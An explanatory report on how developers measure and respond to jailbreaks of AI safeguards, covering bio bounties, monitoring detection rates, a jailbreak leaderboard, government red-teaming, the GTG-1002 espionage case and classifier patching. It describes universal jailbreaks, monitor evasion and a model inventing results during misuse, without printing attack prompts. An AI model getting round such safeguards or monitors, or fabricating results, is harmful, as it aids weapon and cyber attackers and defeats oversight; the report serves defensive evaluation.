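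OpenAI has run several biology bounties. In its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), researchers looked for one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set a similar challenge for OpenAI's next model, and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the GPT-5.5 bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward.

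| Bounty | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A universal jailbreak of the CBRN safeguards | $1,500 to $26,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | One prompt that gets answers to all ten questions | $25,000 for the first; $10,000 for the first team to do it with several prompts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | One prompt that gets answers to all five questions, in the Codex desktop app only | $25,000 for the first |
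| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

These conditions affect what a bounty can detect. If a technique had an independent 80% chance of getting an answer to each question, it would clear all ten questions in the GPT-5 bounty 11% of the time and all five in the GPT-5.5 bounty 33% of the time. The GPT-5.5 bounty was therefore more likely to reward a fairly reliable technique. If neither bounty had a winner, the GPT-5.5 result would be somewhat better evidence of robustness, but only for people using Codex on a desktop computer.

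For GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI also required the winning prompt to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation. A technique that got every answer but triggered moderation would not win the full prize. This rule makes sense if triggering moderation leads to a quick ban, but an attacker who already has the answers may not mind losing the account.

The biology bounties also provide no evidence about hacking. OpenAI has a public bounty for other kinds of unsafe behaviour, but according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, it excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers in occasional private programmes.

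### Difficulty, or the price of a report

Anthropic's figure of $520 an hour assumes that a skilled tester who spends 50 hours will succeed. A tester deciding whether to take part has to allow for failure:

expected pay per hour = reward × chance of winning ÷ hours spent

If only one in ten testers who spend 50 hours finds a top-rated jailbreak, the expected pay falls to $52 an hour. With OpenAI's $50,000 reward, a tester with a 1 in 20 chance of winning after 100 hours of work would average $25 an hour. Many people with these skills can earn more than that in an ordinary job. OpenAI's earlier bounties promised the full reward only to the first winner, so anyone who suspected others were ahead had even less reason to try.

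A successful report shows how much effort a jailbreak took, but when no report arrives, the developer needs to know how many people tried and for how long. Sharma and colleagues published an estimate of the hours testers spent on Anthropic's first classifier bounty, which makes the bounty's result informative. Anthropic also planned to track the number of active testers in its later programme. OpenAI's announcements give the size of the reward but not how much effort it attracted.

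Even after many hours of testing, a lack of reports doesn't show that nobody found a jailbreak, because a finder may keep it or sell it instead of reporting it. A bounty can be lower than the highest black-market price, since many people would refuse to sell to a criminal, but it has to pay those people enough to keep looking.

For the same reason, OpenAI's increase in the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 is hard to interpret. Jailbreaks might have become harder to find because safeguards improved, or more valuable because models became more capable, or too few good testers might have applied. OpenAI gave no reason. It also applied the higher reward to GPT-5.5, which was already in the programme, so the increase can't simply measure how much harder GPT-5.6 was to break.

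On its own, a bug bounty reward shows the price at which people who accept the programme's terms will report a jailbreak. It measures how difficult jailbreaking is only if the developer also publishes how many people took part, how many hours they spent and how often they succeeded.

### Who hears about the result

Anthropic and OpenAI both require participants in their biology programmes to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms, quoted in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without consent. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

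Secrecy about a jailbreak is reasonable while it still works, but harder to defend once the developer has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. They propose that testers be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix, and to tell governments and other affected developers.

Both writers have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Their evidence that confidentiality deters skilled testers is mainly comments on an internet forum, so it can't show how many are deterred. But their complaint that developers grade reports themselves, often against unpublished criteria, doesn't depend on those comments.

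OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of its biology bounties. When it made the programme permanent, it didn't say whether anyone had won the previous bounty. OpenAI's staff know the results and can use them when they judge the safeguards, but outsiders can't tell whether nobody won or somebody won within a day. Publishing totals would solve much of this, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest figures for how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long they take to fix.

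Companies without a bounty may learn even less. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. If such a company receives few official reports, the reason may only be that people have nowhere useful to send them.

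### Monitoring ordinary traffic

Unlike a bug bounty, which invites people to attack a model, offline monitoring looks for uninvited attacks. Anthropic uses it to estimate how often users get past the real-time classifiers, to find new jailbreaks, and to count how often the classifiers block harmless requests. But because of limits on retention and privacy, the estimate can't include conversations that Anthropic has deleted or isn't allowed to read.

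A monitor's count of bypasses is hard to interpret without knowing how many it misses. Anthropic's planned test on bounty traffic could show what share it misses. As an invented example, suppose 40 bounty participants get past the classifiers and the monitor flags 30 of them, a detection rate of about 75%. If the same monitor then finds six successful attackers among ordinary users, the best estimate is that there were eight in total.

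With only 40 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 60% to 86%, which corresponds to between seven and ten attackers. Real attackers are also probably harder to detect than bounty participants, who have no reason to hide and all ask about the same test questions, but the estimate assumes that both are equally easy to detect. A fairer test would include some testers who try to avoid notice and ask different questions, and the staff who review the alarms shouldn't know which accounts belong to testers.

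False alarms limit monitoring too. If ten of a million users are attackers, a monitor that catches eight of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000 will produce about 108 alarms, about 100 of them for innocent users. Reviewers have to investigate every alarm, and making the monitor more sensitive to catch the other two attackers will give them more work.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's real-time monitors caught 94.8% of dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of dangerous cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples. A single missed cyber case matters less if, as OpenAI expects, a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needed only five dangerous exchanges and the monitors had an independent 80.6% chance of catching each, all five would get through about three times in 10,000.

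A universal jailbreak undermines that calculation. If a technique evades the monitor in one exchange, it will probably evade it in the next, so an attacker's chance of going undetected over many exchanges could stay close to the chance for a single one. To support a claim that monitoring makes up for a jailbreak, OpenAI would need detection rates for conversations that used a jailbreak, which it doesn't report separately.

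Enforcement also requires knowing who the user is. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each of their users. If a business leaves the identifier out, OpenAI may know that someone using a shared account is misusing the model, but not who.

Threat intelligence covers places that a developer's own records don't. Anthropic pays firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen credentials belonging to customers who are exempt from the classifiers. The searches for jailbreaks are directly relevant to Anthropic's forecast of how often a public universal jailbreak would be available. The firms can confirm that a technique is for sale or in circulation, but they may never find one that a small group shares privately.

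### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Bounties and monitoring leave the developer in charge of the evidence. In July 2026, FAR.AI launched a leaderboard to try to compare companies from outside. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke existing jailbreaks into 67 components and built a tool that combines them. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-built ones on each of four leading models. The tests covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

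| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Experts succeeded with 77% of their attacks on Grok 4.5, compared with 6% for random search. They did not tailor the attacks to any one model or subject, so a determined attacker might do better. The dollar figures are the cost of searching with FAR.AI's own toolkit, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns against reading them as market prices. Someone who had to build such a toolkit first would pay more.

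The results for Grok and Gemini are strong evidence because a successful attack proves that the weakness exists. They also show that the difference from other developers' safeguards is a matter of engineering. Timm and colleagues drew most of the jailbreak components from published research, code repositories and online communities, and other developers already use defences that stop them. But the test recorded only whether safeguards failed, not how much uplift the answers would give an attacker.

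A single score can also hide changes in opposite directions. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number than Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI could truthfully report that it had fixed the biology weaknesses found in this test, even though random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

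Timm and colleagues also use these attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model fails if a known or easily discovered version of the attacks can reliably get it to give practical help with a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack. Failing means that the developer hasn't adopted defences its competitors already use. A developer that cited a pass as proof of adequate safeguards would be misusing the standard, because it omits many attacks and Timm and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee security.

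The attackers generally adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because developers patch exact prompts that circulate widely, while the underlying method often still works. Threat intelligence can miss these adapted attacks. A developer that searches forums for working prompts could conclude that no public jailbreak works on its model, even though a reader of the same forums could make one work with modest changes.

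Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the security company 0DIN found in June that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Claude Fable 5 on its first day. The article counts 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, so it also supports the view that Anthropic's safeguards had improved. The finding may not conflict with FAR.AI's results. Hall doesn't show that the 11 were universal, and a technique that worked on half the requests in a subject would not count on FAR.AI's leaderboard. FAR.AI also tested the model in July, when Anthropic might already have fixed some of the 11.

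### What zero successes prove

A test with no successes still puts a limit on how common successful attacks are likely to be. Let *p* be the share of attacks of a certain kind that would work. If a tester picks *n* of them independently at random, the chance that none works is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the largest *p* that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5% and solve:

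*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3 ÷ *n*

If more than 0.2% of attacks (one in 500) worked, a test of 1,500 attacks would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one that did.

FAR.AI's result doesn't quite meet the conditions, because experts chose 500 of the attacks and repeatedly used a small number of effective components. Those attacks were therefore neither random nor independent. The calculation is more reliable for the 1,000 random attacks alone, which give a limit of 0.3%. The expert-guided attacks add evidence, because they worked much more often on the weaker models, but this formula can't measure how much.

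Timm and colleagues calculate that their components can form more than 100 million combinations. If the random attacks were a fair sample of these, the result would be consistent with as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks in the tested class, which is 0.3% of 100 million.

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak. Suppose one combination in 10,000 is a universal jailbreak. A test of 1,500 attacks would find none about 86% of the time, while an attacker who made 20,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of finding at least one. The test would usually miss a weakness that a patient attacker could find with the same tool. FAR.AI's estimate of over $14,000 expresses the same limit in money, and that sum would deter a casual user more than a well-funded group.

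The limit also applies only to the kind of attack in the sample. A thousand failed fixed attacks put no numerical limit on the success rate of dynamic attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly adjusts a prompt in response to what the model does. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in February 2026 as an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

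### The institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models on which FAR.AI found nothing. According to OpenAI's system card from 9 July 2026, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing up to that date, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. The jailbreaks also appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public tests of hacking skill.

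OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks that AISI reported and worked to mitigate them before the launch. AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient for general release and committed to more testing with AISI.

Both organisations could be right about the same model because their tests differed in several ways. AISI could adapt its attacks as it learned, while FAR.AI used fixed attacks. AISI tested successive versions before launch, while FAR.AI reported results from the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had fixed the specific weaknesses AISI had found. OpenAI also gave AISI the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the monitor that decides what to block, and immediate notice of each classifier's decision, none of which a real attacker would see.

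That access makes it hard to translate the "hours" into the time an outsider would need. A tester who can read why the monitor blocked a request can correct the next attempt, while an outsider sees only a refusal and may lose the account after a few tries. But a weakness is still real if the tester had help finding it. A developer needs both testing with extra access, which is good for discovering whether universal jailbreaks exist, and testing with ordinary access, which better measures how much effort they take a real attacker.

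OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make finding one take attackers considerable time and effort. AISI's results are consistent with such jailbreaks existing, but they raise doubts about whether OpenAI has achieved its aim. If OpenAI believes an outsider would need far longer than AISI did, it could test that by giving equally skilled people only an ordinary account and recording how long they take.

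OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the best one barely changed the model's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks (83.0% compared with 83.6%). Against the safeguards in place at the time, it succeeded on 10% of tasks, and after further work by OpenAI it succeeded on none. This is useful evidence that OpenAI repaired one weakness, but even a search that large doesn't show how many others AISI's experts, or anyone else, could still find.

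The 83.0% is also relevant to the argument that jailbreaks help their users little because they make the model's answers worse. Anthropic had evidence that jailbreaks degraded answers about chemical and biological weapons. This cyber jailbreak barely degraded the answers, so OpenAI could not rely on that effect as extra protection against it.

AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop and that AISI could not verify OpenAI's final fix. FAR.AI's fixed attacks later found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5, making it the second model on which experts found one and fixed attacks did not.

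In an undated talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies described the same pattern more widely. His team had broken every system it tested, though the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. He found that a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Safeguards therefore don't improve automatically as models become more capable, and the increase to seven hours is better evidence of progress than any claim that a system is unbreakable.

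The public has limited access to these findings. By late October 2026, AISI's blog had covered the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.5 and other models but had no post about the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers depend on one paragraph in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI deserves credit for including an unfavourable result, but the paragraph leaves out how many rounds AISI ran, how long each jailbreak took and whether AISI confirmed the repairs.

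Results also go out of date when a model changes. In August, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol while the July version remained in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work. It reported using the same safeguards for both. A jailbreak test of the July version is still relevant to the August versions, but someone has to repeat it to find out whether they behave the same way behind those safeguards.

### Misuse in the field

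Testers can show that a bypass is possible, but only a case of misuse shows that someone with harmful aims found one and used it. In November 2025, Anthropic published an account of such a case, an espionage campaign it had detected in mid-September. It called the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and attributed it with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group had jailbroken Claude and used it to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and reported that a small number of the attacks succeeded.

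In this case, the model's refusals failed against a capable attacker. The evidence about monitoring is mixed. Anthropic noticed the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the victims, but the group had already broken into some of its targets. If a developer claims that monitoring will stop misuse before it causes unacceptable harm, the time between the first attack and the ban matters as much as whether staff notice the attack.

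GTG-1002's hacking campaign provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards were adequate, because that standard concerned CBRN weapons. It is also unclear how much uplift the group received. State hackers already have considerable skill, and Claude sometimes invented results or claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The campaign may have shown mainly that a model can save experts a great deal of labour, which is still dangerous but differs from enabling a novice to do something new.

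Other reports describe attackers without identifying the safeguard that failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack plans, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports are evidence that attackers want jailbreaks, but they would count against a particular developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate only if they showed which model the attackers used, what help it gave and which protections were in place.

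A threat report with few serious cases is hard to interpret because it covers only the attackers whom staff caught. Few cases might mean that the safeguards discouraged attackers, that monitoring missed them, or that they went elsewhere. The last explanation is realistic, since Timm and colleagues found a universal jailbreak on one leading model at a cost of $58 and found none on another.

A developer can plant attacks to help estimate how much its monitoring misses. To find out whether attackers have moved to another company's model, it needs information from that company. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use the agreement routinely and to publish how much they use it.

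## Fixing a bypass and reviewing the decision

A developer can properly fix every bypass it learns about and still have safeguards that fall short of what it claimed, because each fix deals with one technique, while the adequacy determination covers the whole system.

### Four responses to a bypass

| Response | What staff do | What they learn or achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Block the reported technique and close variants of it | This technique stops working |
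| Retest | Attack the repaired system again, with new methods as well as old ones | They learn how hard a bypass is to find now |
| Re-argue | Compare the new evidence with the safeguard claim | They learn whether the decision to release the model still has support |
| Restrict or withdraw | Limit who can use the model or what it will do, or take it offline | They limit the harm while other questions remain open |

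A developer can fix a bypass, retest the system, or review its claim that the safeguards are adequate without doing the other two. It might block a technique without checking whether a slightly different one works, or retest the system without comparing the results with what it claimed at release. It might also review the claim and leave the bypass open, if experts found nothing in the answers beyond what a textbook contains.

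A framework that only requires a developer to patch jailbreaks sets no limit on how often the safeguards may fail, and it doesn't require the developer to ask whether they fail too often. Suppose people publish 50 universal jailbreaks of one model in a year, and the developer closes each within three days. The developer would have an excellent repair record, but a universal jailbreak could be open for as many as 150 days of the year.

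OpenAI's framework goes further and commits the company to reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. But neither it nor Anthropic's 2026 policy requires the developer to restrict a model during such a review.

Doing all four every time would cause problems. Many reports concern minor jailbreaks, and a full review of each would occupy the people who should be fixing the serious ones. Withdrawing a model also cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong. If every jailbreak automatically led to withdrawal, a competitor or a prankster could take a product offline by posting one.

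The developer should decide in advance which bypasses require more than a patch. If it waits until a jailbreak appears, when customers already depend on the model, it will have a strong incentive to decide that a patch is enough.

### How staff repair a classifier

The usual repair for a classifier guard has five steps:

1. Triage. Staff judge how serious the jailbreak is and how quickly to act. Anthropic considers whether the technique is widely known, how broad it is and how good its answers are, what each possible fix would require, and how much the fix would affect legitimate users.
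2. Synthetic variants. A language model receives a few examples of the jailbreak and writes many similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. Anthropic calls this "jailbreak proliferation".
3. Retraining. Staff train the classifier to block the variants, and include harmless requests so that it doesn't learn to block everything that looks similar.
4. Regression tests. These check that the change hasn't damaged something that used to work. Staff replay old attacks, try attacks that they left out of the training, and measure how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks.
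5. Release. Staff put the new classifier into service wherever customers use the model, including on partners' systems.

Staff triaging a jailbreak consider both how dangerous it is and how hard it is to fix, so two equally dangerous jailbreaks could stay open for different lengths of time. That may be unavoidable, but a developer should record the two judgements separately. Otherwise a reader of the records can't tell whether staff waited because the danger was low or because the fix was difficult.

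Anthropic's tests before the release of Claude Opus 4 show what a regression test can look like. Staff applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions to produce 10,000 examples. The safeguards blocked 99.7% of them, so about 30 got through. If that number rose to 300 after a later patch, staff would know that the patch had weakened the classifier somewhere else.

Anthropic's retraining experiment in 2025 also made the classifier block more harmless biology questions. Anthropic thinks it could offset this by adding more harmless advanced biology to the training data. If it couldn't, each patch would make the model a little less useful to biologists, and the company would later face pressure to loosen the classifier.

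Anthropic divides its responses into two tiers. A rapid response adjusts the classifiers without major changes to the rest of the system, and Anthropic can often complete it in 1 to 10 days. A long-term response is for sophisticated attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness and may need a new kind of defence, and it takes weeks to months. In the companion report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic gives a looser aim of "days to weeks", depending on how serious the threat is.

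Computing takes up very little of this time. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, which is less than three hours in total, or about 1% of a ten-day response. The rest presumably goes on confirming the report, deciding what to do and releasing the change. Anthropic says the release alone can take days. A developer that wants faster repairs would therefore gain more from rehearsing those steps than from speeding up the training.

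Jailbreaks in the long-term tier are harder to handle for a framework that relies on patches. An attacker in Anthropic's threat model needs help over weeks or months, and such a jailbreak might remain unpatched for that long. During that time, the developer can protect people only by restricting the model or catching those who use the jailbreak.

### The 2024 experiment behind rapid response

Anthropic's method comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a paper that some of the company's staff worked on. Defences meant to resist every attack had a poor record, and people had publicly broken even some of the best within hours of release. The paper therefore measured how well a defence could recover after its developer had seen a few attacks succeed.

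The researchers used six known jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o and two smaller models with openly available weights. A classifier checked each user's input before it reached the model. The researchers gave the defence one or more successful examples of each strategy, and a language model generated 1,000 variants per strategy. They then tested five ways of using those variants to block attacks.

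Each defence faced two kinds of new attack. In-distribution attacks used a strategy the defence had already encountered to make different harmful requests. Out-of-distribution attacks used an altered version of the strategy, as an attacker might after noticing that the original no longer worked.

Retraining the classifier worked best. After training on one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of in-distribution attacks by an average of 99.6% and that of the altered attacks by 93.6%. It refused few additional harmless requests, but Peng and colleagues think this was partly because they had tuned it on the same kind of ordinary conversations they used to count refusals.

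Another defence, which searched the input for fixed patterns of text, did nearly as well as retraining against familiar attacks but much worse against altered ones. A developer that only blocks the wording of a reported jailbreak should expect the same result.

Across both kinds of attack, the retrained classifier let through 12% of attempts when it learned only from the original examples and about 1.3% when it had 1,000 variants per strategy. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less than adding more variants. The attack success rate was roughly 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, though it didn't fall steadily in between.

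A persistent attacker could still succeed at a rate of 1.3%. If every attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 53 attempts. The other layers have to stop people from making that many attempts, for example by suspending accounts after repeated suspicious requests.

Some of the experiment's conditions favoured the defence. Peng and colleagues designed the altered attacks themselves, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the defence worked might find attacks that exploit it. The harmful requests came from a general test set, so the results are weak evidence of how the defence handles specialist questions about weapons. Most importantly, the researchers assumed that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. They measured what happens once staff have an example, but not how long staff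 take to get one.

Anthropic's 2025 test was more realistic in one respect, because it used about 16,000 prompts from human testers. Retraining the classifier reduced the success of later attacks roughly twentyfold, which is close to what Peng and colleagues found for altered attacks. But the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier, so they had no chance to adapt to the retrained one. The test therefore shows how well a patch handles attacks that were already coming, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the patch.

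### How long a patch holds

Anthropic found that training a classifier against one category of jailbreak can also protect against categories it has never seen, so the company expects continued remediation to make the whole system more robust. If that is right, the developer in the earlier example should see fewer than 50 new jailbreaks in the following year.

Some later evidence supports this. 0DIN's counts of working jailbreaks fell with each new Claude model, and Computer Weekly reports that AISI's testers have needed longer to break newer models. However, these figures compare whole models, and developers change much more than patches from one model to the next.

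The same evidence shows the limits of patching. 0DIN found that old jailbreaks worked on Fable 5, and FAR.AI's testers got known methods to work again with modest changes. AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing while OpenAI was working on repairs.

So a patch probably works well against someone who copies a published jailbreak and less well against someone who understands why it worked. To measure this, a developer could keep a record of every jailbreak it has patched, give skilled testers a fixed number of hours to make each one work again, and repeat the test whenever the model or the classifier changes. If testers could revive most of them in an afternoon, the developer would know that its patches delay skilled attackers only briefly, however quickly it had made them.

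### How often a universal jailbreak is open

A jailbreak stays open for the days before staff notice it, plus the time they then take to patch it. Faster patching shortens only the second part.

Suppose people find four universal jailbreaks of a model per year, at random times, and each stays open for 30 days from discovery to repair. The average number open at any moment is

*m* = jailbreaks per year × average days open ÷ 365 = 4 × 30 ÷ 365 = 0.33

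If the discoveries are independent, the number open on a given day follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events. The chance that none is open is e^(−*m*), so the chance that at least one is open is

1 − e^(−*m*) = 1 − e^(−0.33) = 28%

Simply adding up the days would give 33%, because it counts days twice when two jailbreaks are open at once.

Suppose that staff miss one of the four for a whole year, while the other three still stay open for 30 days each. The average number open rises to (3 × 30 + 365) ÷ 365 = 1.25, and the chance that at least one is open rises to 71%.

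| Jailbreaks in an average year | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| Four, each open 30 days | 0.33 | 28% |
| Four, each open 15 days | 0.16 | 15% |
| Three open 30 days, one open a year | 1.25 | 71% |
| Three open 15 days, one open a year | 1.12 | 67% |
| Three closed immediately, one open a year | 1.00 | 63% |
| Three open 30 days, one open 90 days | 0.49 | 39% |

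When staff notice every jailbreak, halving the time each stays open nearly halves the risk of exposure, from 28% to 15%. When they miss one for a year, halving the time for the other three reduces the risk only from 71% to 67%, and closing those three immediately would still leave it at 63%. Finding the missed jailbreak after 90 days instead of a year would reduce the risk to 39%, even without faster repairs. With these inputs, better detection reduces the risk much more than faster patching does.

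The 71% is an average over many years. Because the timing is random, two long-lived jailbreaks will sometimes overlap, and at other times none will be open. The calculation also treats all jailbreaks as equally dangerous, but a technique that anyone can find online for three days may do more harm than one that a single hobbyist keeps private for a year. Discoveries may also bunch together, such as in the weeks after a release, when many people start testing a new model.

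A year without detection is plausible, since Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its classifiers were missing from contractors' chats.

Anthropic's forecast of how often a universal jailbreak would be available covers only publicly known jailbreaks. A jailbreak that goes unnoticed for a year is probably private, so the forecast could be correct even if someone had access to the model's dangerous abilities all year.

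Once staff know how a jailbreak works, they can search past conversations for earlier uses and estimate how long it had been available, provided the developer has kept the records. If several jailbreaks turn out to have been available for months, detection is failing, even if staff fix each one within a day of discovering it.

Outsiders can also shorten the time a bypass goes unnoticed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI support public programmes for disclosing safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also warn that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work, and that a developer needs good basic security practices before starting a programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers can't find and fix weaknesses at scale without effective channels for outside researchers.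 The exposure example supports their argument, since one report that reveals a long-lived jailbreak could reduce exposure more than months spent making retraining faster.

### Plans for regular reassessment

The developer still has to turn what it detects into a decision about the model. AISI has proposed a general procedure for this, which it describes in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It asks developers to take five steps:

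1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards. These include "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other protections effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, partly from third parties.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so.

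The last step makes a plan for further testing part of the original decision. Without that plan, a developer with excellent test results would not have shown that its safeguards are adequate, because AISI expects the safeguards' strength to change as people develop new jailbreaks. AISI also recommends showing the justification to relevant outsiders, who could then criticise the plan before anything goes wrong.

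The requirements a developer writes in the first step determine what it measures. If it writes that safeguards must stop novices from getting help with a biological weapon, each reassessment has to test whether they do. In its summary of the principles, AISI doesn't say how often developers should reassess or how bad a result must be before they restrict the model. A developer could therefore follow all five steps and leave both decisions for later.

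A separate AISI document about its own tests lists developments after which AISI would test a model again. These include the discovery of new ways to circumvent safeguards and significant updates to the system, such as new tools or a service that lets customers retrain the model. A developer that combined these triggers with a fixed schedule would retest after an important jailbreak without waiting for the next planned date.

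### A trigger based on estimated risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, go further and connect test results to a limit on risk. They build on the principles of AISI, where some of them work. Their hypothetical developer claims that its AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from a certain kind of misuse above a threshold, *T*, and keeps checking that claim for as long as people can use the assistant.

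The developer first writes a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need. Hired testers and bounty participants then try to get the assistant to answer them. For each tester, the developer records how many requests the assistant has answered after a given amount of time spent trying to evade the safeguards.

It then estimates how that delay would affect novices, which Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count a novice's project as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. The expected harm per year is

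*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from one success. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to continue. The developer calculates *R* with the protected assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

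Safeguards enter the model as a delay. If a novice needs *r* answers, can use *Q* answers per day, and must spend *E*(*r*) days getting past the safeguards, then

*p* with safeguards, at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p* without safeguards, at time *r*/*Q*

In words, the novice makes the same progress but reaches each stage later, and many will give up first.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this produces a trigger. Suppose 100 novices start a project each year. With an unguarded model, a novice who works for 40 days has a 1% chance of success, and 50 of the 100 would persist that long. That gives 0.5 expected successes a year. Safeguards add 100 days of work on jailbreaks, so a novice needs 140 days for the same 1% chance, and only 5 would persist that long. Expected successes fall to 0.05 a year.

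The developer has set its threshold at 0.1 successes a year above what would happen without the model, and success without the model is rare enough to ignore. If 10 novices would persist for 110 days, the model reaches the threshold when the time spent on jailbreaks falls from 100 days to 70. The developer therefore has to act when testers need close to 70 days, even though nobody has misused the model. A universal jailbreak that took one day to apply would bring the expected number of successes a year back to nearly 0.5, five times the threshold.

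Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer follow three policies. First, it releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. Second, it continues to test the safeguards after release, and lets testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets as a real attacker could. Third, if it predicts from these tests that the risk will exceed the threshold, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

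The example combines all four responses: the developer patches jailbreaks every 24 hours, tests continuously, recalculates the risk as results arrive, and restricts access if the patches don't bring the risk down. Quick patches would not satisfy the policy if testers kept finding new jailbreaks with less and less effort.

An ordinary test can understate how much patches help, because a tester who finds a universal jailbreak can use it on every request at once. A real novice might have time to use only a few answers a day, given the rest of the project, and the next update could block the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the developer update the safeguards whenever a tester has obtained as many answers as a novice could use in a day. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can make several variations of each one, give them to different testers and see how far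 each tester gets before the patches block the jailbreak.

### Whether a month is soon enough

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month limit is arbitrary. To check whether it could work, they simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices need time to make progress on their projects. A one-month limit therefore left enough time to respond.

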